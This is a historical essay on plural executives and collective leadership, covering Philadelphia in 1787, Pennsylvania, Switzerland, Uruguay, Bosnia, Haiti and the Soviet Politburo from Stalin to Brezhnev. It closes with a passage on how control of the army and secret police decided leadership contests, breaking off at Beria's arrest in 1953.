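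## Plural executives in democracies, 1776–2026

In 1787, the delegates drafting the United States constitution in Philadelphia considered having three people head the new government. On June 1, James Wilson of Pennsylvania moved that the executive be one person. According to James Madison's notes in Teaching American History's *The Design of the Executive*, Edmund Randolph of Virginia called a single executive the "fœtus of monarchy" and saw no reason why three men could not act as vigorously and quickly as one. Wilson replied that a single executive would be the best safeguard against tyranny.

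On June 4, 1787, James Wilson predicted at the Constitutional Convention that three equal executives would quarrel constantly and that their quarrels would spread to the rest of the government and then to the public. He thought an odd number of members would not help, because executive questions often have more than two sides and each member might back a different one. Elbridge Gerry said that in military matters the result would be "a general with three heads". The states voted 7–3 for a single executive, according to Madison's notes (ConSource, *Monday June 4. In Committee of the whole*). George Mason, who missed the vote, warned that the delegates were creating an elective monarchy and said that they could have trusted several executives with greater powers. Benjamin Franklin expected the first executive to be a good man, but nobody knew who would come later, and he thought the executive's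 power would grow until it ended in monarchy.

Franklin knew the alternative well because he was then president of Pennsylvania, where the executive was a council whose president had almost no power of his own.

### Hamilton's case against several executives

Alexander Hamilton defended the choice of a single president in *The Federalist 70*, a newspaper essay of March 1788. He wanted an executive with "energy", and thought that one person could act more decisively, secretly and quickly than a group, and a small group more so than a large one. He objected both to a group of equals, such as Rome's two consuls, and to a single magistrate who needs a council's consent.

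Alexander Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 70 that people often oppose a plan because they had no part in making it or dislike those who did, and that once they have objected, pride keeps them from giving way. He accepted such opposition in a legislature, where delay can prevent bad laws and the argument ends when a law passes. He saw no such benefit in an executive, because a member who disagrees with a measure can obstruct it at every stage of carrying it out.

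Hamilton also thought that sharing executive power makes it hard to tell who is at fault. The governor of New York shared only the power of appointment with a council, and some of the appointments were scandalous. The governor blamed the council, which blamed his nominations, and voters could not tell whom to believe. Hamilton considered this one of the weightiest objections to a plural executive, since officials more often deserve to lose the public's trust than to stand trial.

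He then argued, contrary to Randolph, that a small council is more dangerous than one man, because an "artful leader" can combine the influence of all its members, while the public watches a lone executive more closely. He thought that even a dozen members could combine too easily. His example was the decemvirs, ten men who, according to Roman tradition, took charge of the state around 450 BC to write down its laws and then refused to give up power.

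Hamilton's argument for a single executive depends on the public being able to act on what it sees. The French could see what Bonaparte was doing after 1799 but had no lawful way to remove him. The American president would face elections and a separate Congress, so the argument is much stronger for a single executive under those limits than for single executives in general.

### Pennsylvania's council, 1776–1790

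Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 replaced the governor with a Supreme Executive Council of twelve. Voters in Philadelphia and in each of eleven counties elected one member for three years, and a third of the seats came up each year. Anyone who served three years in a row had to stay out for the next four. Each year the Assembly and the council together chose one of the twelve as president. He was commander in chief, but he could lead troops in person only on the council's advice and for as long as it approved. The text in Teaching American History's *Pennsylvania Constitution* sets the quorum at five, so if a majority of those present decided, three members could act for the whole council.

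No president came close to taking over, though the council had less power to seize than most executives. It appointed judges and officers but could not veto laws, and the single-chamber Assembly dominated the state. CSAC's *Introduction to Ratification in Pennsylvania* (2023) describes a long contest between the Constitutionalists, who defended the constitution, and the Republicans, who wanted to replace it. Opponents of the constitution boycotted the first Assembly to deny it a quorum. The constitution also required oaths that kept its opponents out of government, so for a time all twelve members of the executive came from one side of politics. PHMC's *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*, an account by the state's historical commission, concludes that the oaths produced one-party rule.

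Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution was hard to change. Only a Council of Censors, which voters elected every seven years, could call a convention, and it needed a two-thirds vote. In 1783 the Republicans won a majority on the council but not two-thirds. The Censors reported that the executive council was expensive, slow in emergencies and too hard to hold to account, and recommended a single governor, according to *The Decline and Fall of the State Executive Council* (2026). The dissenters accused them of trying to put one citizen on a throne. When the Censors met again in June 1784, the Constitutionalists had a majority of four, and after three months the Censors voted that no convention was necessary.

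In 1789 the Pennsylvania Assembly, by then under Republican control, called a constitutional convention without going through the Council of Censors. The constitution of 1790 replaced the Supreme Executive Council with an elected governor. Thomas Mifflin, the council's last president, became sole executive, but he did so by winning an election. He served a fixed term, and the legislature could impeach him.

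Most of the other original states also began with a council that could restrain the governor, and nearly all later abolished it. *The Decline and Fall of the State Executive Council* attributes this mainly to imitation of the federal government. In Maine, which kept its council until the 1970s, critics also argued that the council could not keep up with a much larger state government. New Hampshire voters still elect a five-member council separately from the governor, and a majority of its members can block the governor's nominations and most large contracts.

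### Switzerland since 1848

In October 2026 Guy Parmelin, the president of Switzerland, announced that he would leave the government at the end of the year. Parliament is due to elect his successor on December 9, according to Swissinfo's *Candidates line up to replace Swiss government minister Parmelin* (2026). The winner will take his seat on the seven-member Federal Council but will not inherit the presidency, which passes to another councillor every year.

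The *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1999) forbids a president to serve two years in a row. By custom, members of the Federal Council take turns as president, and newcomers wait until their seniors have served. The president chairs meetings and can order precautionary measures in urgent cases, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council*. The president's vote counts double in a tie. Otherwise the president is one of seven ministers, each of whom runs a department, and the council makes its important decisions by majority vote.

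A Swiss federal councillor who wanted a reliable majority would need three allies but could not appoint them. Parliament fills each seat separately by secret ballot, and a winner needs more than half the valid votes. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council election*, members of parliament can vote for any eligible citizen in the first two rounds, even one who is not an official candidate.

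In 2007 parliament used this freedom against Christoph Blocher, the dominant figure in the country's largest party, the Swiss People's Party. It gave his seat to Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a member of the same party who had not been a candidate. His defeat shows that leading the largest party does not secure a seat, though Blocher was not trying to become a dictator. Parliament has refused to re-elect a sitting member only four times, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council elections since 1848*, and members serve for ten years on average.

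According to Swissinfo, the Swiss parliament cannot dismiss federal councillors between elections, and they cannot dissolve parliament. Similar protection left the French Directory, whose members were replaced one a year, deadlocked with its legislature. But a newly elected Swiss parliament votes on all seven council seats within weeks, so a party that wins an election can change the executive without soldiers.

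Referendums gave Switzerland's governing party a reason to share seats on the Federal Council. The Radicals, who had won a short civil war in 1847, at first held all seven. From 1874, opponents who collected enough signatures could force a popular vote on a new law, and Catholic conservatives used this to defeat one law after another. In 1891 the Radicals gave them a seat. Since 1959 the main parties have divided the seats by an informal formula, and none has a majority. Party sharing may help explain why the council has lasted, but it cannot explain how the council survived its first 43 years, when the Radicals held every seat.

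Switzerland's parliament elects a general only when the country mobilizes a large part of its army. The last, Henri Guisan, gave up his command in 1945. In 1939 parliament also gave the Federal Council sweeping emergency powers. Its seven members held these powers jointly, so no councillor gained an advantage over the rest. But the council was slow to return them, and in 1949 voters narrowly approved an initiative to restore normal lawmaking.

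### Uruguay's two experiments

José Batlle y Ordóñez, twice president of Uruguay, admired the Swiss system and in 1913 proposed replacing the presidency with a council of nine. Uruguay had a history of civil wars and strong presidents, and he thought a council would make dictatorship harder. His opponents, some in his own party, forced a compromise that kept a president alongside the council, though a later generation tried something closer to his original plan.

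| | 1919–1933 | 1952–1967 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive | A president and a separate nine-member council | A nine-member council |
| Elections | Direct, with a third of the council replaced every two years | Direct, with all nine seats filled every four years |
| Council seats for the two main parties | Two-thirds and one-third at each election | Six and three |
| Army and police | Under the president | Under the council |
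| End | Coup by the president | Popular vote |

The compromise gave the council finance, education and public works, and left the president with foreign affairs, the army and the police. Gabriel Terra became president in 1931, during the Depression, and blamed the divided executive for the government's failure to deal with it. On March 31, 1933, he dissolved both the council and parliament. The police carried out his orders, the army did not intervene, and the council had no forces of its own.

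Terra also needed political allies. Luis Alberto de Herrera, who led the largest faction of the rival National Party, supported the coup, and the constitution of 1934 divided the Senate equally between the leading factions of the two parties. Terra abolished the council and ruled by decree for a time, but he never became as independent of his partners as Octavian did. He left office in 1938.

In 1951 President Andrés Martínez Trueba of Uruguay proposed replacing his own office with a council, and voters agreed. The council's presidency rotated each year among members of the majority party, and no separate president controlled the police. The National Party won the 1958 election, its first national victory in more than ninety years, and took over the six majority seats peacefully. But the economy stagnated, prices rose rapidly, and members of the majority often belonged to rival factions.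 Many Uruguayans came to believe that nobody was in charge, much as Hamilton had predicted. In November 1966 they voted to bring back a single president.

In June 1973, six years after the change took effect, President Juan María Bordaberry and the armed forces dissolved parliament. The military removed him in 1976 and ruled until 1985.

### Bosnia and Haiti

Bosnia and Herzegovina adopted a three-member presidency in the Dayton peace agreement of 1995. One member is Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, and the chair rotates every eight months. Two members can outvote the third on many questions, but the third can declare that a decision damages a vital interest of his or her territory. The decision then goes to legislators from that member's territory or group, who can cancel it by a two-thirds vote within ten days.

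In Bosnia and Herzegovina's three-member presidency, no member can appoint the other two, and few voters would accept another ethnic group's member as sole ruler. Under reforms made in 2005, the three command the army by consensus. Sharing power this way also leads to deadlock. After the elections of October 2018, a dispute over relations with NATO delayed a new national government for fourteen months.

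Bosnia's presidency has also had outside help. Foreign troops have been in the country since the war ended. In 1997 the international High Representative gained the power to impose laws and dismiss officials, and in 2001 used it to dismiss the presidency's Croat member, Ante Jelavić, who was promoting separate Croat self-government. It is impossible to know whether the three members would have kept sharing power without this help.

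Haiti's Transitional Presidential Council had much weaker foundations. It took office in April 2024, after gangs had overrun much of the capital and Prime Minister Ariel Henry had agreed to resign. Political parties and other groups chose its nine members, seven of whom could vote, and the chair rotated. Haiti had no elected president or sitting parliament. The council dismissed one prime minister in November 2024 and appointed another, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé.

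In January 2026 a majority of the voting members tried to dismiss Fils-Aimé too. The United States supported him and imposed visa restrictions on several members, and the dismissal did not take effect. The council handed power to Fils-Aimé, its own appointee, when its mandate expired on February 7, 2026, before any election had taken place. No sitting institution had clear authority to dismiss him, but gangs held most of the capital, so he controlled far less than a dictator would.

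### The design and its surroundings

No member seized sole power in any of the five councils of formal equals (Pennsylvania, Switzerland, Uruguay after 1952, Bosnia and Haiti). Terra overthrew a council, but he was a separate president who controlled the police. Three of the five councils gave way to a single executive, one through a convention, one through a popular vote and one when its mandate expired. Hamilton's warnings about delay and confused responsibility fit several of these cases well, but his warning about an artful leader who unites the council behind him fits none.

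It is harder to say how much credit the plural design deserves. In Switzerland, parliament fills every seat on the executive council, and no councillor has an army. These features of the design are a more likely reason the country avoided one-person rule than its courts, because the supreme court must apply federal laws even when they conflict with the constitution. But the features work only if parliament is independent and soldiers obey the law. A single Swiss president facing the same parliament, cantons and voters might also have stayed within the law, as American presidents generally did.

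Uruguay provides the best comparison because the same two parties competed under each system. In 1933, the president, who had separate control of the police, overthrew the constitution. The council of nine did not do so, but a single president helped to overthrow the constitution in 1973. This is some evidence for keeping armed force under joint control. But by 1973 Uruguay had been through years of guerrilla violence and the army had become far more involved in politics, and the council had faced neither problem.

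Five councils are too few to show that takeovers are rare, even if they were independent cases. If each had a 45 percent chance of being taken over by one of its members, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them would be. The five are also not a random sample. In Switzerland and Uruguay, rival parties were strong enough to demand a share of the executive, and parties that strong might have restrained a single president as well.

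## Soviet collective leadership from Lenin's last years to Brezhnev, 1922–1982

On paper, the Communist Party's Central Committee elected the Politburo, the small group that made the main decisions in the Soviet Union, so Politburo members could not choose their colleagues, just as Swiss federal councillors cannot. But one Politburo member ran the office that placed party officials around the country, and those officials had a large say in who sat on the Central Committee. Joseph Stalin ran that office from 1922, Nikita Khrushchev from 1953 and Leonid Brezhnev from 1964, and all three rose above colleagues who had started as their equals or superiors.

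### Stalin and the circular flow of power

The Central Committee made Stalin General Secretary in April 1922. A month later Vladimir Lenin, who headed the government and dominated the party, had the first of several strokes. The Politburo then had seven members. Besides Lenin, at least two were better known than Stalin: Leon Trotsky, who ran the army, and Grigory Zinoviev, who ran the party in Petrograd (later Leningrad). Gregory explains in *Lenin's Brain* that members could argue freely until a majority formed, and then they all had to support its decision. He attributes Stalin's victory over the others to the General Secretary's power to set the Politburo's agenda and control appointments.

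Stalin's appointments of party officials looked like routine administration. The party needed secretaries for every province, city and district, and his staff kept the personnel files and made thousands of assignments a year. In a letter dictated in December 1922, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power, and in January 1923 he added that the party should find a way to move him to another job. After Lenin died in January 1924, Zinoviev and his ally Lev Kamenev persuaded the Central Committee to keep Stalin in his post because they wanted his help against Trotsky.

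The political scientist Robert V. Daniels called the system that grew out of these appointments the "circular flow of power". Mark Kramer describes how it worked in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project:

1. The party leader and his allies choose lower-ranking officials, and can dismiss them.
2. Those officials vote for the delegates to the party congress.
3. The delegates elect the Central Committee.
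4. The Central Committee elects the highest party bodies, including the leader.

Each step after the first was an election in which the voters had reason to please the person they were supposed to hold to account. Boris Souvarine, an early French Communist, wrote in his biography of Stalin, on marxists.info, that by the congress of 1923 "the delegates were chosen by the machine". At the congress of December 1925, Kamenev told the delegates that Stalin could not unite the party's leadership, but they backed Stalin's side by 559 votes to 65. The dissenting votes came almost entirely from Leningrad, where Zinoviev picked the officials. Within weeks Stalin sent allies there to replace them.

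Stalin could also gain votes without waiting for members to leave, because party congresses enlarged the Central Committee from 27 full members in 1922 to 71 in 1927.

Historians disagree about how much loyalty these appointments secured. Harris (2005), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, sets out the usual account, in which Stalin gave party secretaries jobs and security of tenure and they gave him votes. He adds that in the late 1970s scholars began to doubt that Stalin could count on these officials' personal loyalty, and that the archives have strengthened those doubts. The power of appointment did not guarantee that secretaries would stay loyal, but it let Stalin remove those who didn't, as the career of Nikolai Uglanov shows. As party secretary in Moscow, Uglanov helped Stalin defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, but in 1928 he sided against Stalin, who then had him replaced.

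### Stalin's changing allies

Stalin never took on all his rivals at once. Each time he attacked one group, another helped him. According to History Today's *Stalin and the Communist Party in the 1920s*, he appeared to be a mediator among more prominent men, and he offered to step down at the congresses of 1923 and 1927.

| Years | Stalin's main allies | Their opponents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
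| 1923–25 | Zinoviev and Kamenev | Trotsky | Trotsky gave up control of the army in January 1925 |
| 1925–27 | Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky | Zinoviev and Kamenev, whom Trotsky joined in 1926 | All three lost their Politburo seats in 1926, and the party expelled them in 1927 |
| 1928–30 | Newer Politburo members, such as Vyacheslav Molotov and Kliment Voroshilov | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | All three lost their Politburo seats in 1929–30 |

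In early 1926 five of the Politburo's nine full members were men who later became Stalin's victims: Trotsky, Zinoviev, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. Together they had the votes to stop him. But Bukharin wanted to let peasants keep selling their grain on the market, which Trotsky and Zinoviev thought would hold back industry and enrich the better-off peasants. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky therefore helped to expel two men whose votes they would need two years later. The far-sighted rulers in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model might have refused, but Bukharin either did not look that far ahead or thought Trotsky and Zinoviev were the greater danger.

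Party rules also made it hard to organize against Stalin. In 1921, at Lenin's urging, a party congress had banned factions, or organized groups within the party. Politburo members broke this rule if they met privately to plan a vote, but Stalin could talk to officials all day as part of his job as General Secretary. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev to complain about Stalin. Trotsky's supporters later published notes of the conversation, and Stalin used them as evidence that Bukharin was forming a faction.

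By the end of 1930, Stalin was the only one of the seven Politburo members of 1922 who still had a seat. Between 1936 and 1938 he had Zinoviev, Kamenev, Rykov and Bukharin shot. He also turned on the officials who had risen under him. Khrushchev said in a 1956 speech that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 Central Committee members and candidates elected at the 1934 congress. Once Stalin could do this, he hardly needed the committee's votes. Kramer counts only six Central Committee meetings in the last twelve years of Stalin's life, lasting ten days in all.

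### The separation of 1953

Stalin had led both the party and the government since 1941. When he died on March 5, 1953, Georgy Malenkov became premier and also remained the most senior party secretary. On March 14, under pressure from his colleagues, Malenkov gave up his place in the Secretariat, the office that handled party appointments, and Khrushchev became its senior member. The leaders later arrested one of their own, the police chief Lavrenty Beria, and in September Khrushchev took the title of First Secretary.

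Malenkov seemed to have kept the better post. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, notes that people considered the premiership the country's most important office because both Lenin and Stalin had held it. For a while the leaders seemed to share power. When Chinese officials asked a Soviet delegation in 1954 who its top leader was, it answered "collective leadership". The Chinese at first guessed Nikolai Bulganin, partly because he was physically imposing and often spoke first at public meetings.

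Malenkov took some care not to look like a new Stalin. He objected when the party newspaper, *Pravda*, gave his speech at Stalin's funeral more prominence than his colleagues', and when a doctored photograph showed him between Stalin and Mao. But he also became popular. In August 1953 he promised more consumer goods and lower taxes on farms, and peasants began to call an overfull glass of moonshine a "malenkovskii".

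Malenkov's colleagues held this popularity against him. In January 1955 they accused him of courting public favor and brought up his old ties to Beria, and in February he lost the premiership. Torigian argues that Malenkov and Khrushchev disagreed little about policy and that Khrushchev started the contest because he wanted to dominate. Bulganin became premier, but Molotov and Voroshilov had wanted to give the post to Khrushchev, which would have reunited the premiership and the party leadership less than two years after the leaders had separated them.

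Khrushchev meanwhile used the Secretariat much as Stalin had, promoting regional party secretaries. More than a third of the full members of the Central Committee elected at the February 1956 congress were new. In the same bulletin as Kramer, David Wolff of the Cold War International History Project judges that Khrushchev was better than any rival at winning loyalty and getting people he trusted onto the committee.

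Khrushchev next targeted Molotov, the foreign minister. At a Central Committee meeting in July 1955, he attacked Molotov's opposition to friendlier relations with Yugoslavia. Malenkov joined in, though he had just lost his own post. So did Maksim Saburov, the chief economic planner, who compared Molotov's behavior to Beria's. In May 1956 several colleagues wanted Molotov to stay at the Foreign Ministry a little longer, but Khrushchev got his way. Malenkov, Saburov and Molotov did not act together against Khrushchev until 1957.

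### June 1957

By June 1957 Khrushchev had given the other leaders two reasons to revolt. In May a new law had broken up many of the industrial ministries in Moscow and put their factories under regional councils. *The Anti-Party Group*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, presents the revolt as a reaction to this program. Torigian thinks Khrushchev's behavior mattered more. On May 19 Khrushchev had told a gathering of writers and other intellectuals, many of them outside the party, about his disagreements with Molotov. Kaganovich, a veteran of Stalin's circle, later wrote that this turned a majority of the leaders against Khrushchev. Brezhnev's rough notes of the June meetings also record more complaints about how hastily decisions were made than about the decisions themselves.

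But the reform probably influenced who joined. The Politburo, called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966, had eleven full members. Seven opposed Khrushchev: Molotov, Malenkov, Kaganovich, Bulganin, Voroshilov, Saburov and Mikhail Pervukhin. Six held senior government posts, and Voroshilov was the ceremonial head of state. Khrushchev could count on two party secretaries, Mikhail Suslov in Moscow and Aleksei Kirichenko in Ukraine, and on Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy premier. The split largely followed the division between party and government that the leaders had made in 1953.

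*'She Saved Him'* (Brown, 2025) reconstructs the crisis from the original shorthand record of the Central Committee meeting that followed. Nobody took official minutes of the Presidium's sessions on June 18–21, so the account depends heavily on what the winners said afterward and on later memoirs.

On Tuesday, June 18, Khrushchev's opponents persuaded him over lunch to call a Presidium meeting that afternoon, saying they needed to settle the speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. Suslov and Kirichenko were away, and the full members present divided six to two against him. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, was 65 kilometers from Moscow. According to Brezhnev, Bulganin had sent him to a training exercise so that he would miss the meeting. As a candidate member, Zhukov could speak but not vote.

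Just before three o'clock, while the leaders were gathering to meet Hungarian journalists, Mikoyan whispered to Ekaterina Furtseva that the Leningrad business was a pretext. Furtseva was the party chief of Moscow and, like Brezhnev, a party secretary and candidate member of the Presidium. Brezhnev asked her what they should do, and she told him, "We must get Zhukov." Accounts differ on which of them made which telephone calls. Zhukov raced back by car and arrived late. Khrushchev and Mikoyan insisted that the Presidium could not decide anything until all its members were present, and the meeting broke up for a diplomatic reception.

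The full Presidium met on Wednesday, and the count was now seven to four against Khrushchev. His side needed two opponents to switch sides, and he and Mikoyan had tried overnight to persuade some of them but failed. They played for time by making sure that speeches had no time limit and that the candidate members spoke too. A story that Furtseva talked for six hours is probably exaggerated, but she took a prominent part, and her opponents attacked her for it. By evening, the members had still not voted.

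Neither side was yet asking for Khrushchev's complete disgrace. His opponents wanted members to take turns chairing the Presidium. Even Zhukov, by his own later account, had suggested replacing the post of First Secretary with a secretary for general matters, which would have kept Khrushchev in the leadership with less power.

Meanwhile, Khrushchev's supporters were bringing the Central Committee to Moscow. Zhukov supplied military aircraft, and members arrived from Kiev, Gorky, Sverdlovsk and as far away as Kyrgyzstan. The KGB, or security police, sent cars. Furtseva rallied members living in the capital. On Friday, June 21, twenty members led by Nikolai Ignatov got into the Presidium's meeting and demanded that the whole Central Committee settle the question. According to a later CIA report, the KGB's chairman, Ivan Serov, let them through security. Some of Khrushchev's opponents shouted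 that tanks would come next, but they gave in.

The Central Committee met from June 22 to June 29. Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of having approved the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. He did not mention that Khrushchev had also taken part in Stalin's purges. Suslov, as chairman, let members heckle the accused. Some biographers treat the meeting as a formality, but Brown thinks the result was less certain, because Khrushchev's side spread its strongest speakers over several days and still worried about losing some of the older members.

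No one on the Central Committee voted for Khrushchev's opponents, and Molotov abstained. The decree, reprinted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Khrushchev Expels the 'Anti-Party Group'*, removed Malenkov, Kaganovich and Molotov from the Presidium and the Central Committee. It did the same to Dmitry Shepilov, a candidate member of the Presidium who had joined them. The decree cited Lenin's ban on factions and named only these four, which concealed from the public that the "faction" had been a majority of the Presidium. According to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Party Group*, Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia and Malenkov went to run a power station in Kazakhstan.

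The committee also enlarged the Presidium from eleven full members to fifteen. The nine new members, including Zhukov, Furtseva and Brezhnev, supported Khrushchev and formed a majority even without him and his three earlier allies. Only two of the seven who had opposed him, Bulganin and Voroshilov, kept full seats.

Khrushchev's opponents had won a majority in the Presidium but had done little to prepare the Central Committee, which had the formal power to elect and dismiss the Presidium. Kramer calls this the only time after the mid-1920s that the leaders went into a Central Committee meeting without agreeing on the result beforehand. Torigian points out that the committee had never before overruled the Presidium's majority, and he thinks Khrushchev departed further from established practice than his opponents did. He also stresses the opponents' fear that the army would arrest them. The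 circular flow of power explains why Khrushchev wanted the committee to decide, but its members could not have reached Moscow in time without Zhukov's planes.

### October 1964

Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov in October 1957, and in March 1958 he replaced Bulganin as premier while remaining First Secretary, which ended a five-year separation of the two posts. The historian Roy Medvedev, in *Khrushchev in retirement* (Marjorie Farquharson's blog, 2020), describes Khrushchev's power by the autumn of 1964 as limitless in a way that only Stalin's had been. But his colleagues removed him in two days, so he had not reached one-person rule.

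By then Khrushchev had upset the officials who saved him in 1957. New party rules in 1961 required regular turnover on committees at every level. In 1962 he divided most regional party organizations into separate branches for industry and farming, and many secretaries lost half their territory. In the usual account of the circular flow, officials support the leader in return for secure jobs, and Khrushchev was no longer providing that security.

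Khrushchev had also let others run the Secretariat. After his deputy there had a stroke in 1963, Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny shared much of the work. During 1964 they and others sounded out Central Committee members one by one and won over the KGB head, Vladimir Semichastny. In September a former bodyguard of Ignatov's warned Khrushchev's son about the plot. Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into it and left for a holiday on the Black Sea.

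Dissent's *Khrushchev in Retirement* describes Khrushchev as in good spirits at his dacha on October 12, 1964. That evening a colleague phoned from Moscow and asked him to return for a meeting about agriculture. He flew back with Mikoyan on October 13, and the Presidium's members criticized him for the rest of the day. Only Mikoyan suggested that Khrushchev keep one of his posts. Khrushchev agreed to resign, and on October 14 the Central Committee heard a long indictment from Suslov and accepted the resignation without debate.

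| | June 1957 | October 1964 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidium | Seven of eleven full members opposed Khrushchev | Nearly all wanted him out of both posts |
| Secretariat | Every secretary except Shepilov supported him | Leading secretaries organized the plot |
| Central Committee | His opponents had not secured its support | The plotters had canvassed members for months |
| Army and KGB | Their heads helped him | The KGB's head joined the plot, and the army did not intervene |

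The newspapers announced that Khrushchev had asked to retire because of his age and poor health, but foreign Communists heard other reasons. The CIA (1964) thought one of the most plausible accounts was the briefing that the party secretary Boris Ponomarev gave to Austrian Communists. Ponomarev's first complaint was that Khrushchev had made the quarrel with China personal. However, the CIA found little evidence of which complaint had finally prompted the plotters to act.

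Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues that Khrushchev's fall was not inevitable, even though so many people had turned against him. In Torigian's account, Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures, the timing mattered a great deal, and the plotters thought they were taking a serious risk. The warning Khrushchev received in September supports this argument, because he learned of a possible plot several weeks before it succeeded and still had the authority to dismiss Semichastny or call the Central Committee himself.

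The committee that removed Khrushchev also resolved that one person should not again be both First Secretary and premier. Brezhnev became First Secretary and Alexei Kosygin became premier. The rule restored the 1953 arrangement, but it left the First Secretary's influence over appointments intact and did not cover the third major office, head of state.

### How far Brezhnev broke collective rule

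The new leaders argued with one another. Permyakov, Dzhalilov and Pivovarov (2022), in *After Khrushchev*, found intense discussions of farming and industrial planning in the working notes of Presidium meetings from October 1964 to June 1965. Brezhnev was not clearly in charge. According to a CIA study of the period, Podgorny and Alexander Shelepin, another party secretary, seemed to have more real power than he did in the first months, and the Secretariat was the most important place where they competed.

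Brezhnev moved his rivals out of the Secretariat. At the end of 1965 Podgorny became head of state, a post that ranked higher on paper but had little control over party officials. Shelepin moved to the trade unions in 1967 and lost his Politburo seat in 1975. Brezhnev also gave local officials back the job security that Khrushchev had taken away. The party reunited its regional branches within weeks of Khrushchev's fall and dropped the turnover rules in 1966. That year Brezhnev also took Stalin's old title of General Secretary.

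In May 1977 the Central Committee removed Podgorny from the Politburo, and in June Brezhnev replaced him as head of state. Brezhnev then held two of the three top offices without breaking the 1964 rule, which barred the party leader only from the premiership.

Some historians conclude that Brezhnev had become a dictator in all but name. Wolff groups him with Stalin as an autocrat whose Central Committee simply approved what he put before it. By the early 1970s, Brezhnev had taken over much of Kosygin's role in diplomacy. In 1972 he and President Nixon signed the first agreement limiting nuclear arms, although Brezhnev was neither premier nor head of state. Five of the eleven Politburo members of 1966 had lost their seats by the end of 1977, and no colleague is known to have made a serious attempt to remove him.

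Others see Brezhnev as first among equals. Six of those eleven members, including Kosygin and Suslov, were still in the Politburo at the end of 1977. Foreign officials noticed that Brezhnev wanted to consult his colleagues before answering an unexpected proposal. By then he was also seriously ill and relied more and more on a few senior colleagues. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda go furthest, recording no move by Brezhnev to concentrate power. This is hard to reconcile with the removal of Podgorny and Shelepin, and it suggests that their measures can miss a leader who gains power slowly through ordinary party procedures.

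The evidence fits a position between these views. Brezhnev had ended the equality of 1964, since he could remove one colleague at a time as long as the others went along. But he kept their support by consulting them and leaving most of them in their jobs, and Khrushchev's fall had shown what a leader risked by doing otherwise. No one can know whether they could still have removed him in 1977, because they apparently never tried.

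Kosygin resigned in October 1980, and Nikolai Tikhonov, an old associate of Brezhnev's from Ukraine, became premier. The posts of party leader and premier remained separate, as they had been since 1964, but Brezhnev now had an ally as premier. Brezhnev was still General Secretary and head of state when he died on November 10, 1982.

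## Command of the army and secret police in leadership contests, 1953–1990

Khrushchev survived the leadership crisis of June 1957 with the help of the defense minister's aircraft, and the men who removed him in October 1964 had won over the head of the KGB beforehand. The Central Committee formally made the decision in both cases. Torigian compares four such contests to find out what actually settled them: the arrest of the Soviet police chief Lavrenty Beria in 1953, the 1957 crisis, the arrest of China's "Gang of Four" in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping's displacement of Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, between 1977 and 1981.

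He uses newly available documents and memoirs to ask the same questions about each case, and contrasts his answers with an older view. Political scientists such as Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that leaders keep power by reliably rewarding the people whose support they need. Daniels's circular flow of power is a related theory.

| Question | Older view | Torigian's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
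| Why do people back one leader over another? | Jobs, favors or popular policies | Prestige, old ties and grudges, and damaging information |
| Who decides? | A known group of voters | Whichever body the winner manages to put in charge |
| What do the army and police do? | Carry out the decision | Choose which decisions to carry out |

Torigian calls these leadership contests a "knife fight with weird rules". He thinks the rules have some influence, since winners try hard to look lawful and losers usually accept defeat rather than split the party.

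He chose the years after Stalin and Mao because the dangers of a dictator were then fresh in people's minds. If collective leadership failed even then, he reasons, it is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. That inference is weaker than it looks because the two dictators also left their colleagues with weak institutions, grudges over past bloodshed and files full of compromising documents, so these may have been unusually bad times to start sharing power.

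### Beria's arrest, June 1953

After Stalin's death Beria ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs (MVD), which included the secret police. The ministry had its own troops, and its men guarded the Kremlin. Even the army's Moscow district was under a supporter of his, Pavel Artemyev, who had earlier commanded police troops. Beria also ran the nuclear weapons program.

Beria was friendly to his colleagues. He had Molotov's wife released from prison and complained if Khrushchev went a day without telephoning. He also banned torture and reopened some of Stalin's false cases. But the reforms made him popular, and he began sending the Presidium critical reports on how the party was running Ukraine and Lithuania, based on his police's findings. Khrushchev wrote a similar memorandum on Latvia, so the policy can't have been the main objection. In Torigian's account, Beria's colleagues feared his private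 sources of information and what he could prove about their part in Stalin's crimes. Khrushchev and Malenkov would not talk at Malenkov's home for fear of hidden microphones, though they later said that nobody had been listening.

The CIA heard of a party document that accused Beria of moving two police divisions into Moscow for a coup. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup.

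Beria's colleagues could have outvoted him, but they doubted they would leave the room safely afterward. Khrushchev explains in Time's *Khrushchev* that the Presidium's bodyguards obeyed Beria, who could have ordered them to arrest everyone else. Khrushchev therefore needed armed men from outside the police. One marshal refused, but General Kirill Moskalenko, an air-defense commander, agreed. Ten other generals and marshals joined him, including Zhukov, who believed Beria had once tried to have him arrested. Zhukov suggested a large military exercise at Kalinin, northwest of Moscow, to get Artemyev out of the capital.

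The Presidium met in the Kremlin on June 26, with the officers waiting in a nearby room. No official transcript has been found, and the participants' accounts conflict. In his draft speech, Malenkov proposed only to remove Beria as deputy premier and put him in charge of the oil industry. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Malenkov lost his nerve and pressed the button that summoned the officers before anyone had voted, but he told an adviser that the members voted first. Mikoyan apparently expected Beria to get the oil job. Zhukov thought that some of those present took the arrest for a military coup.

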